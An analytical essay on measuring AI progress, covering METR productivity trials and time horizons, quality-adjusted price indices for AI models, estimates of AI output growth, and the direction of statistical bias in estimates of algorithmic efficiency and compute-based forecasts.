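Joel Becker and colleagues at METR ran the best-known trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

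Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues pooled experiments on 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company, and found that those given an AI coding assistant completed 26% more units of work. This measure is narrower than METR's because it counts submitted changes, not their quality or how long each took. The company trials also found larger gains among less experienced programmers, whereas METR's volunteers knew their projects so well that the AI had less to add.

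METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, recruited 57 programmers for more than 800 tasks. Those returning from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the true gains were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. If AI cuts the time for three tasks by 60% and for seven others by 10%, the average saving is 25%. If the programmer holds back the first three, the measured saving is only 10%. METR decided to change the design because fewer people will agree to work without AI as the tools become more useful.

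Asking people how much AI speeds them up is easier than measuring it, but much less reliable. Anthropic employees with access to its strongest internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and the 2025 trial showed that programmers can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. METR also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. But it used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the estimate isn't an independent check on benchmarks.

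### When real use ran ahead

Early in 2026, agents completed some software projects that should have been too long for them, going by METR's figures. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. After about two weeks and $20,000 of computation, they had produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build a working version of the Linux operating system's core. The programs it compiled ran slowly, and it still used parts of an existing compiler. Even so, a person would have needed many weeks or months to write it, far longer than the time horizon of about 12 hours that METR measured for Opus 4.6.

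A compiler is an unusually favourable case because the language has an exact definition and plenty of tests already exist. Planned Obsolescence estimates that agents have a time horizon of more than a hundred hours on work like this, and much less on ordinary software tasks. Long projects also divide more easily than short ones. Several people can't usefully share the job of fixing one bug, but a team of people or agents can often work on the parts of a month-long project in parallel. The hours one person would need may therefore exaggerate how hard a long project is for AI. In January 2026 the author forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, then raised that to more than 100 hours after seeing Opus 4.6.

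## What AI costs at constant quality

The computation for Carlini's C compiler cost about $20,000. The cost of the same job a year later depends on how fast the price of a given capability falls. Published estimates range from 7% a year to 900-fold a year, depending on the method and the level of capability. Developers sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model. They usually charge per million tokens and publish their prices. But a token from a better model is worth more, so anyone tracking AI prices has to decide how to adjust for quality, as statisticians do with microprocessors.

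### A hedonic index for AI models

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) applied the two main index methods to one set of 21,024 list prices, covering 3,208 models from 86 providers. Most of the prices came from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's web pages. Each one combines the prices of input and output tokens in a ratio of three to one. The results don't reflect the unpublished discounts that large customers often negotiate.

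For quality, Zhu built a capability scale much like the one Ho and colleagues introduced in 2025, using 4,605 scores of 782 models on 64 benchmarks. Ten of the benchmarks serve as anchors. They have scores from models released both before and after July 2024, so they hold the old and new parts of the scale together. The regression is

ln(price) = a + b × capability + month effect,

where b is the premium that sellers charge for capability and the month effects trace the price at constant capability. The typical value of b was 0.56, which means that a model one standard deviation more capable than another cost about 75% more. The premium shrank over time, so Zhu re-estimated the equation in overlapping windows of 13 months.

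From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index, which tracks the prices of unchanged models, fell by 0.07 a year in logs, or 7%. The hedonic index, which adjusts prices for capability, fell by 0.51 a year, or about 40% (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89). The average list price rose by 0.07 a year, but the models on sale became 1.46 standard deviations more capable over the period. In the regression, that gain is equivalent to a price fall of 0.58 a year. Subtracting the 0.07 rise gives the 0.51 fall, which therefore comes entirely from better models at similar prices.

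The price at constant quality fell in steps when new models arrived. February and September 2025 account for half the total change. New models in February included DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, and those in September included two small versions of GPT-5. In the three months with the largest falls, models already on sale moved the index by at most 0.002. Intel's chip prices followed the same pattern in the 2010s. The hedonic index showed no net fall from January to July 2026 (its movements add up to +0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28). The yearly rate of 0.51 therefore averages a steep fall in 2025 with a flat first half of 2026.

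An earlier version of the paper put the rate at 0.73 because it included August 2026. August was the only month whose prices came from live web pages instead of the archive, and the two sources listed different products. Of July's 295 listings, 286 were missing from the August data, while the median price change was zero for the 203 models with a price in both months. Zhu concluded that the August drop came from the change of source and ended the series in July. The paper discloses that this decision overrode a rule set in advance and was made after looking at the data.

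### Why an index needs the distances between models

Capability is an estimate, and random error in it makes the link between capability and price look weaker than it is. The regression then underestimates the premium for better models, so the index falls too slowly. Zhu tried three ways of handling this error. The method chosen in advance draws 20 possible capability values for each model from the range its scores allow, which adds noise and cuts the estimated premium to about 61% of its size. The second treats the best estimates as exact. The third, regression calibration, pulls uncertain estimates toward the average of the models that first appeared in the same month. Zhu does not know which is correct.

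Zhu also audited the anchors for signs of contamination. Two models of equal overall capability should do about equally well on any one benchmark, whichever year they came out. Six of the nine anchors that Zhu could test this way failed. Contamination could cause this, but so could other differences between models from different years. Developers themselves reported 40% of the anchors' scores, compared with 19% for the other benchmarks.

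The table gives the yearly fall in the log of price, with and without the six suspect anchors.

| Treatment of error in capability | All ten anchors | Without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws (chosen in advance) | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| Best estimates taken as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

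Removing the six benchmarks hardly changed the order of the models (the rankings with and without them have a correlation of 0.998), but it cut the rate by about half or more under two of the three treatments. Under the random draws, the cut was smaller, at 0.17, and its interval includes zero.

Suppose models A and B sell for $1 and $4 in year 1, and a better model, C, sells for $4 in year 2. To find the price change at constant quality, a statistician uses A and B to estimate what a model as good as C would have cost in year 1.

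| Scale | A | B | C | Year 1 price of a model as good as C | Price change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scale | 0 | 2 | 3 | $8.00 | −50% |
| Second scale | 0 | 4 | 5 | $5.66 | −29% |

Both scales rank the models A, B, C and put C one point above B. On the first scale, a $4 model scores two points higher than a $1 model, so each point doubles the price. On the second, the gap is four points, so each point multiplies the price by only 1.41 and C's extra point is worth less. Zhu's data show the same pattern. If the best estimates are taken as exact, removing the six anchors raises the measured improvement in the models on sale from 1.48 to 1.55 standard deviations but lowers the premium per standard deviation from 1.00 to 0.48.

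In all six versions, the central estimate is between 4.7 and 12.3 times the matched-model rate, so a matched-model index almost certainly misses some improvement. How much it misses is much less certain, and without the suspect anchor benchmarks only one of the three intervals excludes zero. Zhu also points out that the same audit produced the list of suspects, so dropping them shows how much the index depends on those benchmarks but can't confirm that they are contaminated. Barbarino and colleagues' correction to software inflation converts percentage gains on benchmarks directly into quality, and it depends on distances in the same way.

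### The cheapest model at a given score

Some researchers pick a benchmark score and track the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price per token for a given score had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the score. But reasoning models write far more tokens per answer than earlier models did, so an answer can cost more even when the price per token falls.

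In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated cost by multiplying token prices by the number of tokens each model used on the whole benchmark. Using data from April 2024 to November 2025, they kept only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, and estimated how fast the cost of a given score fell.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost, best-value models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
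|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3× | 2.4× to 11.5× | 3.8× |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7× | 5.3× to 25.9× | 7.0× |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 4.7× | 0.7× to 32.2× | 1.6× |

The summary estimate is that the cost of AI at constant quality falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The coding estimate is based on 13 data points and is consistent with no fall.

Part of the decline comes from cheaper chips and from competition, which lowers profit margins. To separate these effects, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open models, which should sell for little more than they cost to run because any company can run them. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of using open models fell 4.6× a year. After allowing for a 30% yearly fall in the cost of computation, they attribute the remaining decline of about 3.2× a year to better algorithms. Epoch AI has since estimated that a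 dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year, which would make the remaining decline 3.1× a year.

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) gives an example from GPQA Diamond. In January 2025 a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% at about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall.

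The price of a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at 66% a quarter (75× a year), and the decline slows to 32% a quarter (4.7× a year) after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge a premium for it. If so, some of the early fall reflects lost market power rather than better technology. The report also warns that developers may tune models to popular benchmarks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. This would make cheap models look closer to expensive ones than they are in use, which would exaggerate the fall.

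Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada working paper, found an even faster decline. They used weekly prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects customers to many providers, and tracked the cheapest model in each of several performance tiers. The price per token fell about 97% a year, or 35×. Meanwhile, the length of models' answers to benchmark questions grew about 2.2× a year, so the cost of an answer fell only 16× a year (35 ÷ 2.2).

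### Why the estimates differ

The table converts these results to yearly factors so that they can be compared. For example, a fall of 0.51 a year in natural logs is a fall by a factor of e^0.51, or 1.7×.

| Study | What it follows | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched-model | Each unchanged model, per token | 1.07× |
| Zhu, hedonic | All listed models at constant capability, per token | 1.7× (1.4× to 2.4× across the six versions) |
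| Gundlach and colleagues | Best-value models at a given score, per benchmark run | 5× to 10× |
| Roodman | Cheapest route to a given score, per question | 13× |
| Korinek and McKelvey | Cheapest model in each tier | 35× per token, 16× per answer |

Longer answers can't explain why Zhu's hedonic index falls so slowly. The index tracks price per token, and longer answers use more tokens, so the price per answer has fallen even more slowly. Adjusting for answer length would widen the gap with the other studies.

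The choice of models explains some of the difference. A hedonic index includes every listed model, even those a careful buyer would avoid, while the other studies track the best deals. Gundlach and colleagues found that including all models cut the rate of price decline by 29% to 66%, depending on the benchmark. But model choice doesn't explain all of the difference, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest listing above a fixed level of capability, and its price fell only 1.6× a year for the median level of January 2025 and 2.3× for the 75th percentile.

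Those levels are modest by current standards, and the price of modest capability falls slowly. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 1.7× a year for the lowest range of GPQA Diamond scores and 31× a year for the highest. The periods also differ. Roodman's data go back to 2023, while Zhu's series includes seven months of 2026 in which prices at constant quality did not change. Over the last eleven months of 2025 alone, the hedonic index fell at a yearly rate of 2.4×.

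Finally, the studies differ in how much weight they give each model. Zhu counted every listing equally, because nobody publishes how much customers spend on each. OpenRouter has data on how many tokens customers used in 2025 for 56 models. A hedonic index for this group fell by a factor of about 7 a year with equal weights and 22 when weighted by tokens, although the intervals are wide and the models come from a single marketplace. These results bring the hedonic method into the range of the others, and suggest that much of the disagreement comes from which models a researcher counts and how heavily.

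The right figure therefore depends on the buyer. A customer who stays with the same model saves about 7% a year. One who switches as soon as a cheaper model reaches the required score probably pays 5 to 13 times less, at least on tasks that resemble benchmarks. A statistical office needs an average weighted by spending, and public data aren't yet sufficient to calculate one.

The price of a finished job remains uncertain. Zhu tried to measure it by multiplying each model's token price by the tokens it used on a standard set of tasks. Artificial Analysis had counted those tokens only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu applied the same counts to earlier months. The three resulting series differ even in direction, with yearly changes of +0.31, +0.79 and −0.48 in logs, and all their intervals include zero. They also cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of cheapest routes, so they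 can't be used to test the 13× figure.

### How a price estimate becomes an output estimate

Korinek and McKelvey used their price series to estimate how fast the American AI industry's real output is growing. They worked out spending on computation from data centres' electricity use, the mix of chips and the rental price of each chip. This spending rose from $90 billion in 2024 to $219 billion in 2025, or 2.4×. They assumed that half went to inference and half to training and research, since companies rarely disclose the split.

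If spending on inference grows 2.4× and its price falls by a factor of 16, the quantity of inference grows about 39×. For training, they multiplied the growth in physical computation, about 3.1×, by Ho and colleagues' efficiency gain of roughly 3× a year, and got about 9×. The simple average of 39 and 9 is 24, which corresponds to their figure of 2,271% growth in 2025.

That result depends on both the price estimate and the averaging. A geometric average of the same two numbers would give about 18.5×, or 1,750%. With the same spending growth, Zhu's hedonic rate would imply that inference output grew 4× instead of 39×, and the matched-model rate would imply 2.6×. These figures are illustrative because the periods don't match exactly, but the choice of price index alone changes the estimate by a factor of 15.

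Compute growth offers a check on the 39× that doesn't rely on prices. Physical computation grew 3.1×, so each unit of it would have had to produce about 12 times as much quality-adjusted output as the year before. Gundlach and colleagues attribute only about 3× a year to better algorithms, which would make output grow about 10×, still an extraordinary rate. The gap between 10× and 39× could come from shrinking profit margins, which Korinek and McKelvey assume were stable, or from cheap models that do better on benchmarks than in use.

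Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the improvement would have added about 4 percentage points to US growth in 2025 if all of it had passed into final goods and services. They give this as an upper bound, because nobody knows how much a better benchmark score is worth to a firm. They accept Syverson's conclusion that mismeasurement did not explain the earlier productivity slowdown, but argue that it may matter more with AI if AI replaces workers. Better chips and free internet services still depended on people's time, which limited how much growth could go unmeasured.

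### AI as capital in the national accounts

National accounts have no separate category for AI. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, a preliminary draft, treat it as capital made up of software, data and computing equipment. Economists measure the cost of using capital for a year as

user cost = price × (required return + depreciation + yearly fall in price relative to other goods).

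The last term covers the loss an owner bears when newer versions make the asset worth less. (The draft subtracts this term, but its own definitions imply that it should be added.) Bontadini and colleagues break it into general inflation, the improvement in capability and the fall in the listed price. With general inflation of 3% and Zhu's figures, the relative price of AI falls by

0.03 + 0.58 − 0.07 = 0.54 a year in logs.

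A statistician who ignored the improvement in capability would get −0.04 and conclude that AI was becoming slightly more expensive relative to other goods. According to Bontadini and colleagues, no official price index captures the fall in AI's price at constant quality.

Most firms rent AI through the cloud. National accounts may count the subscription as a running cost, like electricity, so the AI capital these firms use does not appear among their assets. In a competitive market, the rental price and the purchase price of an asset should fall at the same rate, so API prices can stand in for the price of AI capital that nobody sells outright. That is a strong assumption when investors are covering the industry's large losses. If companies sell below cost to win customers, prices may fall faster than the cost of providing the service.

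### When scores rise because spending does

Although a given score is getting cheaper to reach, the best score is getting more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top model on their three benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. If the price of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the new best score costs ten times as much as the old one. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026), Claude Fable 5 cost $3.14 per task on Artificial Analysis's index and Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.69, even though Anthropic had cut one of its charges by 75%.

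A rising benchmark score can reflect a better model, a larger budget per question or both. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the two by adding the cost of running the benchmark to a regression of score on time. On GPQA Diamond, the best-value models improved by 1.30 a year in log-odds, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), but by 0.68 once the regression held cost constant. Starting from 50%, a score would reach 79% after a year at the first rate and 66% at the second. Cost mattered much less for mathematics and coding, where record scores rose 14% and 12% faster than the cost-adjusted trend.

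The GPQA result is less certain than it looks. When Gundlach and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the seven models that had set records, controlling for cost made no difference. With seven models whose scores and costs both rose steadily, a regression can hardly separate the two effects.

METR reviewed ways to report ability that take cost into account. Each starts from a curve showing the score a model reaches at each level of spending, as in this made-up example.

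| Spending per task | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | 45% |
| $10 | 50% | 65% |
| $100 | 55% | 80% |

Most benchmarks report the score at one level of spending. Here the new model scores 5 points higher than the old one at $1 and 25 points higher at $100, so a tester with a small budget would miss most of the improvement. Price studies instead report the spending needed to reach one score. This works for a score of 50%, which the new model reaches for less than $10. But the old model doesn't reach 80% at any budget in the table, so a fall in price can't be calculated. METR thinks this problem is common, because new models often reach scores that were practically unreachable before at any budget.

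Researchers at METR introduced the expenditure horizon to compare models with people. It is the largest budget at which an AI does at least as well as a person given the same money. It suits tasks on which AI does better with small budgets and people do better with large ones. It has no finite value if the AI does better at every budget, and it can be unstable when AI and human performance rise with spending at similar rates.

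The comparison with people also helps to interpret rising costs, because longer tasks cost more whoever does them. Suppose an agent completes a 2-hour task for $10, and its successor completes a 20-hour task for $100. If people charge $100 an hour, both agents cost 5% of the human price, even though the second task costs ten times as much. If the successor had needed $1,000, it would have cost 50% of the human price, and one more increase of that kind would make it more expensive than a person. A time horizon that counts only tasks the AI can finish for, say, a tenth of the human cost would include the 20-hour task at $100 but not at $1,000.

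### Whether higher inference costs will last

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that METR's chart of time horizons leaves out what the agents cost to run. Over the seven years the chart covers, models became about 4,000 times as large and wrote about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. Efficiency gains offset some of this, but the total cost may still have grown exponentially. If cost rises faster than task length, the newest agents will become less competitive with people even as their time horizons grow.

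Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied to a related argument by Ord. Ord had claimed that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer answers, so customers must pay for more inference each time they want the benefit, whereas a company can spread training costs over all its customers. Ord also thought reinforcement learning gave poor returns, based on a chart that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model. In that chart, 100 times more inference raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, but 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times (100 × 100) more reinforcement learning.

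Epoch AI accepted that using the newest abilities is expensive but doubted that they stay expensive. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total bill fell only about 3× in eight months, or roughly 5× a year. From this and other evidence, Epoch AI put the overall decline at 5× to 10× a year. At the faster rate, a software project that costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI also considered the 10,000× figure unreliable, since OpenAI's chart had no numbers on its compute axis and later methods have probably improved the returns.

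The price studies support Epoch AI on the cost of any particular task. Epoch acknowledges that its own estimate may be too high, because small distilled models do especially well on benchmarks and are less dependable elsewhere. But Gundlach and colleagues found both falling and rising prices in the same data, with a given score becoming 5× to 10× cheaper each year while the best score became 3× to 18× more expensive. Ord is concerned with the rising price of the best score, and his concern applies for as long as companies keep getting their best results by spending more on each answer.

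## Whether the direction of the error can be predicted

An analyst who doesn't know the size of an error may still know whether it makes an estimate too high or too low. If all the errors in an efficiency estimate push it up, for example, the estimate is an upper limit. Statisticians have worked out the direction for several common kinds of error. Their results apply here because many efficiency estimates come from regressions of a model's performance on its release date and its compute or data.

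### Random errors in compute and in scores

Random error in an explanatory variable makes its effect look too small. Suppose y rises by β for each unit of x, and an analyst records x with a random error e. With enough data, the estimated slope approaches

β × var(x) ÷ (var(x) + var(e)),

where var is the variance, a measure of how widely values spread. If the variance of x is 3 and that of the error is 1, the analyst finds three quarters of the true slope. The highest recorded values of x are partly high because errors pushed them up, and y doesn't respond to errors. Hausman (2001), in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, calls this the "iron law of econometrics", because estimates usually come out smaller than expected.

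If random error in x is the only problem, the true slope also has an upper limit. Regressing x on y and inverting the result gives a slope that is too high. This estimate equals the ordinary one divided by R², the share of the variation that the regression explains. If R² is 0.8 and the ordinary estimate is 1, the true slope lies between 1 and 1.25.

Random error in the outcome is less harmful. Noisy benchmark scores scatter the points more widely around the line and widen the confidence interval, but the slope is still right on average. If the error drifts over time, however, the drift looks like progress. The 2025 estimate of 6× a year by Ho and colleagues is e^(0.297/0.168), where 0.297 is the yearly gain in capability from better methods. If contamination had inflated capability by an extra 0.05 every year, the true gain would be e^(0.247/0.168), or a little over 4×. If saturation had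 hidden 0.05 a year instead, it would be about 8×. In their 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues warn that researchers may have adopted more favourable ways of evaluating models over time, which would cause a similar drift.

Pass-or-fail outcomes are another exception, because Hausman shows that even random mistakes in recording them distort the estimates. For example, a model might have a 50% time horizon of 128 minutes and an 80% horizon of 26 minutes by METR's formula. If the grader wrongly fails 16% of correct solutions, the model has to solve 60% of tasks to record a 50% success rate, and 95% to record 80%. The horizons read off the recorded rates are then 82 minutes and 4 minutes, so the same error rate shortens the 80% horizon proportionally far more than the 50% horizon. The growth rate of the horizon is still right if the error affects all models equally and their curves have the same slope.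 Hausman's remedy is to estimate the rate of wrong grades along with the curve.

### How an omitted variable lends its effect

Suppose y depends on both x and z, so that y = bx + cz, and the analyst leaves z out. The estimated slope on x becomes

b + c × d,

where d is the amount by which z tends to rise when x rises by one. The error is positive if c and d have the same sign and negative if they don't. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) describes how researchers informally "sign the bias" by reasoning about these two links, without knowing the size of either.

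Economists faced a version of this problem when measuring how much factories gain from extra workers and machines. A firm that knows it is unusually productive buys more of both, so estimates that ignore this attribute the effect of its productivity to the inputs. Economists call this transmission bias, and Gandhi, Navarro and Rivers trace the idea to Marschak and Andrews in 1944. AI laboratories also know things about their own methods that outsiders don't, and they choose their training compute accordingly.

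### Whitfill's theorem

Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* works out the direction of the error for the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues. Whitfill simplifies their equation by ignoring model size and the floor on the loss, and assumes that the truth is

ln(loss) = constant − β × (ln D + a × years + ε).

D is the number of training tokens and a is the yearly efficiency gain in logs. The last term, ε, is how much better a model's methods are than the typical methods of its year. The 2024 equation treats all laboratories as equally good, so it has no ε:

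ln(loss) = constant − b × (ln D + â × years),

where b and â are the estimates of β and a.

If ln D grows by g a year, the logarithm of the loss falls by β × (g + a) a year. The regression reproduces this total even when it divides it wrongly between data and methods, because ε is unrelated to time. Therefore

b × (g + â) = β × (g + a).

The estimate b comes from comparing models that used more data than others of their time with models that used less. Let C be the covariance between ln D and ε, which is positive if models with more data also tend to have better methods. Let V be the variance of ln D around its trend. Applying the omitted-variable formula to these comparisons gives

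b = β × (1 + C/V).

Putting the two equations together,

â = (g + a) ÷ (1 + C/V) − g.

By Whitfill's theorem, the error in the estimated efficiency gain has the opposite sign to the covariance C. The estimate is right if C is zero, too low if C is positive, because some of the effect of better methods is attributed to data, and too high if C is negative. The theorem requires that data have grown over time, that more data and better methods help, and that C is greater than −V, since otherwise the estimated effect of data would be zero or negative.

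For example, suppose data grow 4× a year and the true efficiency gain is 3× a year. The estimated gain is 2.0× a year if C/V is 0.2 and 5.6× if C/V is −0.2. The overestimate is further off because dividing total log growth by 0.8 changes it more than dividing it by 1.2.

### The simulation and the factor of nine

Whitfill tested the theorem by simulation, using the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper but invented losses. Whitfill set the true efficiency gain at 45% a year, drew unseen differences in model quality at random with a chosen correlation to dataset size, and ran 1,000 simulations for each correlation.

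| Correlation between data and unseen quality | Estimated gain per year |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.5% |
| 0 | 45% |
| −0.5 | 93% |

The formula reproduces both errors if data grew about 2.6× a year and the estimated slope was a quarter too high or too low. Whitfill warns against taking the sizes of the errors too seriously, because they depend on how much unseen quality varies, which nobody has measured.

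The note also tries to infer the direction of the error from real data. β is about 0.37 in experiments that hold methods fixed, but Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04 from their historical records. The logarithm of the efficiency gain is the time trend divided by β, so a β nine times too small would make it nine times too high. Correcting for this would shrink a gain of 3× a year to 3^(1/9), or 1.13×. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho called the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

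Whitfill calls the figure a first pass, since the two estimates of β could differ for many reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the difference to the scale of the models in their data. The formula gives another reason for caution. With a slope of 0.04, data growth of 2.6× a year (0.95 in logs) and the efficiency gain in the 2024 paper (about 0.9 in logs) lower the log of the loss by 0.04 × 1.85, or 0.07 a year. With a slope of 0.37, data growth alone would have lowered it by 0.35 a year, so methods would have had to get worse to produce a fall of only 0.07. That is hard to believe, which suggests that selection explains at most part of the gap between the estimates. The simplified equation has no floor on the loss, which probably explains some of the rest.

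### Whether better methods go with larger runs

Whitfill doesn't claim to know the sign of the covariance. A company with a large dataset probably has good data engineers, who are likely to have good methods too. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that compute also helps researchers find better methods, because they have to run experiments to develop and check them. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* argues that better algorithms make large training runs more attractive, because the same compute then produces a better model. All of these effects would make the covariance positive and the estimated gain too low.

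A laboratory with better methods may not need a large training run. In Whitfill's example, Anthropic has much better algorithms than xAI and cares only about releasing the leading model, so it stops adding data once it is ahead. GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had found better methods. Scarce compute can also keep training runs small. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models and matched or beat the largest version of Llama 3, according to Epoch AI.

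Epoch AI points out that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved. This is weaker evidence for a positive covariance than it looks, because the regression includes the release date, so a shared upward trend doesn't affect C. C depends on whether, among models of the same age, the larger ones had better methods. The recent examples suggest the opposite, though DeepSeek and GPT-5 became famous partly because they were exceptions.

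### Why noisy compute figures exaggerate efficiency gains

Random error in compute estimates works like a negative covariance. Suppose an outsider records a model's compute as twice its true value. The model performs as well as its true compute allows, so for its recorded compute it seems to have poor methods. If the outsider records half the true value, the methods look good. Across many models, high recorded compute goes with seemingly poor methods, which makes C negative. If the error has variance s and V is the variance of true log compute around its trend, then

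b = β × V ÷ (V + s),

which is the formula for random error in an explanatory variable. The estimated slope on compute is too low, and the estimated efficiency gain is too high.

The effect can be very large at the three grades of uncertainty in Epoch AI's compute estimates (a factor of 3, 10 or 31). Suppose compute grows 4× a year, the true efficiency gain is 3× a year, and models of the same age typically differ from the compute trend by a factor of about 7 (a standard deviation of 2 in natural logs). The estimated gain would be 4.0× a year if every compute figure were uncertain by a factor of 3, 10× if the factor were 10, and 45× if it were 31. Real datasets mix all three grades with figures that developers have published, so the actual error is probably smaller than the worst of these.

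Adding release date to a regression makes the problem worse. The lecture handout *Measurement Error* explains that extra variables account for some of the outcome but none of the error in x, which here is compute. Release date absorbs the steady growth in compute and leaves the errors behind, and the regression then attributes some of compute's effect to the date. This may partly explain why Ho and colleagues got 20× a year from their 2025 data when they included the date, but 2.7× without it.

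Tracking the least compute used to reach a given score has a related weakness, because the analyst keeps the lowest estimates. Suppose ten equally efficient models reach a score, and each compute estimate is uncertain by a factor of 10. The lowest estimate will typically be about a ninth of the true value. As more models reach the score over the years, the lowest estimate tends to fall even if methods don't improve, so the measured efficiency gain is too high.

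Some errors in compute estimates are systematic. For example, if an analyst used one curve to infer every model's compute from its benchmark scores, and then regressed the same scores on the inferred compute, the points would fall on that curve and the efficiency gain would seem to be zero.

### What goes wrong in a forecast

Crediting progress to the wrong cause doesn't harm a forecast as long as the causes keep growing together. Suppose compute has grown 4× a year and efficiency, which the analyst doesn't observe, has grown 3×, so effective compute has grown 12×. The analyst sees capability rise by the equivalent of 12× whenever compute rises 4×, and credits compute with all of it. The analyst therefore estimates that effective compute grows as compute to the power of ln 12 ÷ ln 4, or 1.79, and that the efficiency gain is zero. This is the theorem's case in which C/V is 0.79.

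If compute growth slows to 2× a year, the analyst forecasts growth of 2^1.79, or 3.5×, a year. If efficiency keeps improving at 3× a year, actual growth is 6× a year. After three years, the forecast is 42-fold growth and actual growth is 216-fold.

| Growth of compute per year | Forecast | Truth if efficiency grows 3× regardless | Truth if efficiency depends on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3× | None |
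| 2× | 3.5× | 6× | 3.5× |
| 4× | 12× | 12× | 12× |
| 8× | 42× | 24× | 42× |

If compute growth speeds up to 8×, the forecast is too high instead of too low. The last column assumes that efficiency gains come from compute, either through experiments or because the gains depend on scale, so that the logarithm of efficiency grows in proportion to the logarithm of compute. In that case, the analyst who ignored efficiency gets every forecast right.

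An analyst who instead underestimates the effect of compute will also underestimate the slowdown. If random error has reduced the estimated slope on compute to two thirds of its true value, the forecast for 2× compute growth is 12 ÷ 2^(2/3), or 7.6×, when the true figure is 6×.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that efficiency depends on compute. In their model, effective compute determines the time horizon. Researchers find better algorithms faster when they have more compute for experiments, but ideas become harder to find over time. Efficiency eventually grows at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute, as in the fall from 4× to 2×, halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

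Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028, the model predicts that an AI system with a 50% chance of completing a one-month task will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, the date the old trend implies. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

The result depends on the assumption that compute for experiments limits progress in algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this is contestable, and it excludes a future in which AI researchers speed up progress without more chips. Adding human researchers to the model, at the rate OpenAI has been hiring, changes the result little. Halving compute growth then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. In the example above, effective compute would grow about 3.9× a year, much closer to 3.5× than to 6×. GPT-5's small training run doesn't refute the model, because the model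 includes all research compute, and OpenAI's total kept growing.

One test was whether the time horizon rises with training compute at the same rate in different model families. Across the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, a single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for family and benchmark, and 95% after also correcting for how the developers had divided compute between model size and training data. This supports the step from compute to the time horizon, but it doesn't test whether compute drives the discovery of better methods, which accounts for the difference between 3.5× and 6×.

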